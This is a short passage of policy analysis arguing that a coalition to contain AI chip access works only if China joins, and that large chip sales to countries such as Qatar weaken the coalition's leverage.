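The argument for containment holds only if China joins the coalition. If China stayed out, it could make its own chips, sell them to others and use its nuclear weapons to deter anyone from seizing its data centres. Containment can therefore protect an agreement between China and the United States from smaller states, but it can't replace that agreement.

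Chip access also gives the coalition leverage only over countries that have few chips when it forms. The team considers it vital that every country with a very large stock join, and proposes trade restrictions and visa bans if incentives fail. Each sale on the scale of Qatar's adds a country that the coalition would later have to win over, and uses up chips it could have offered.
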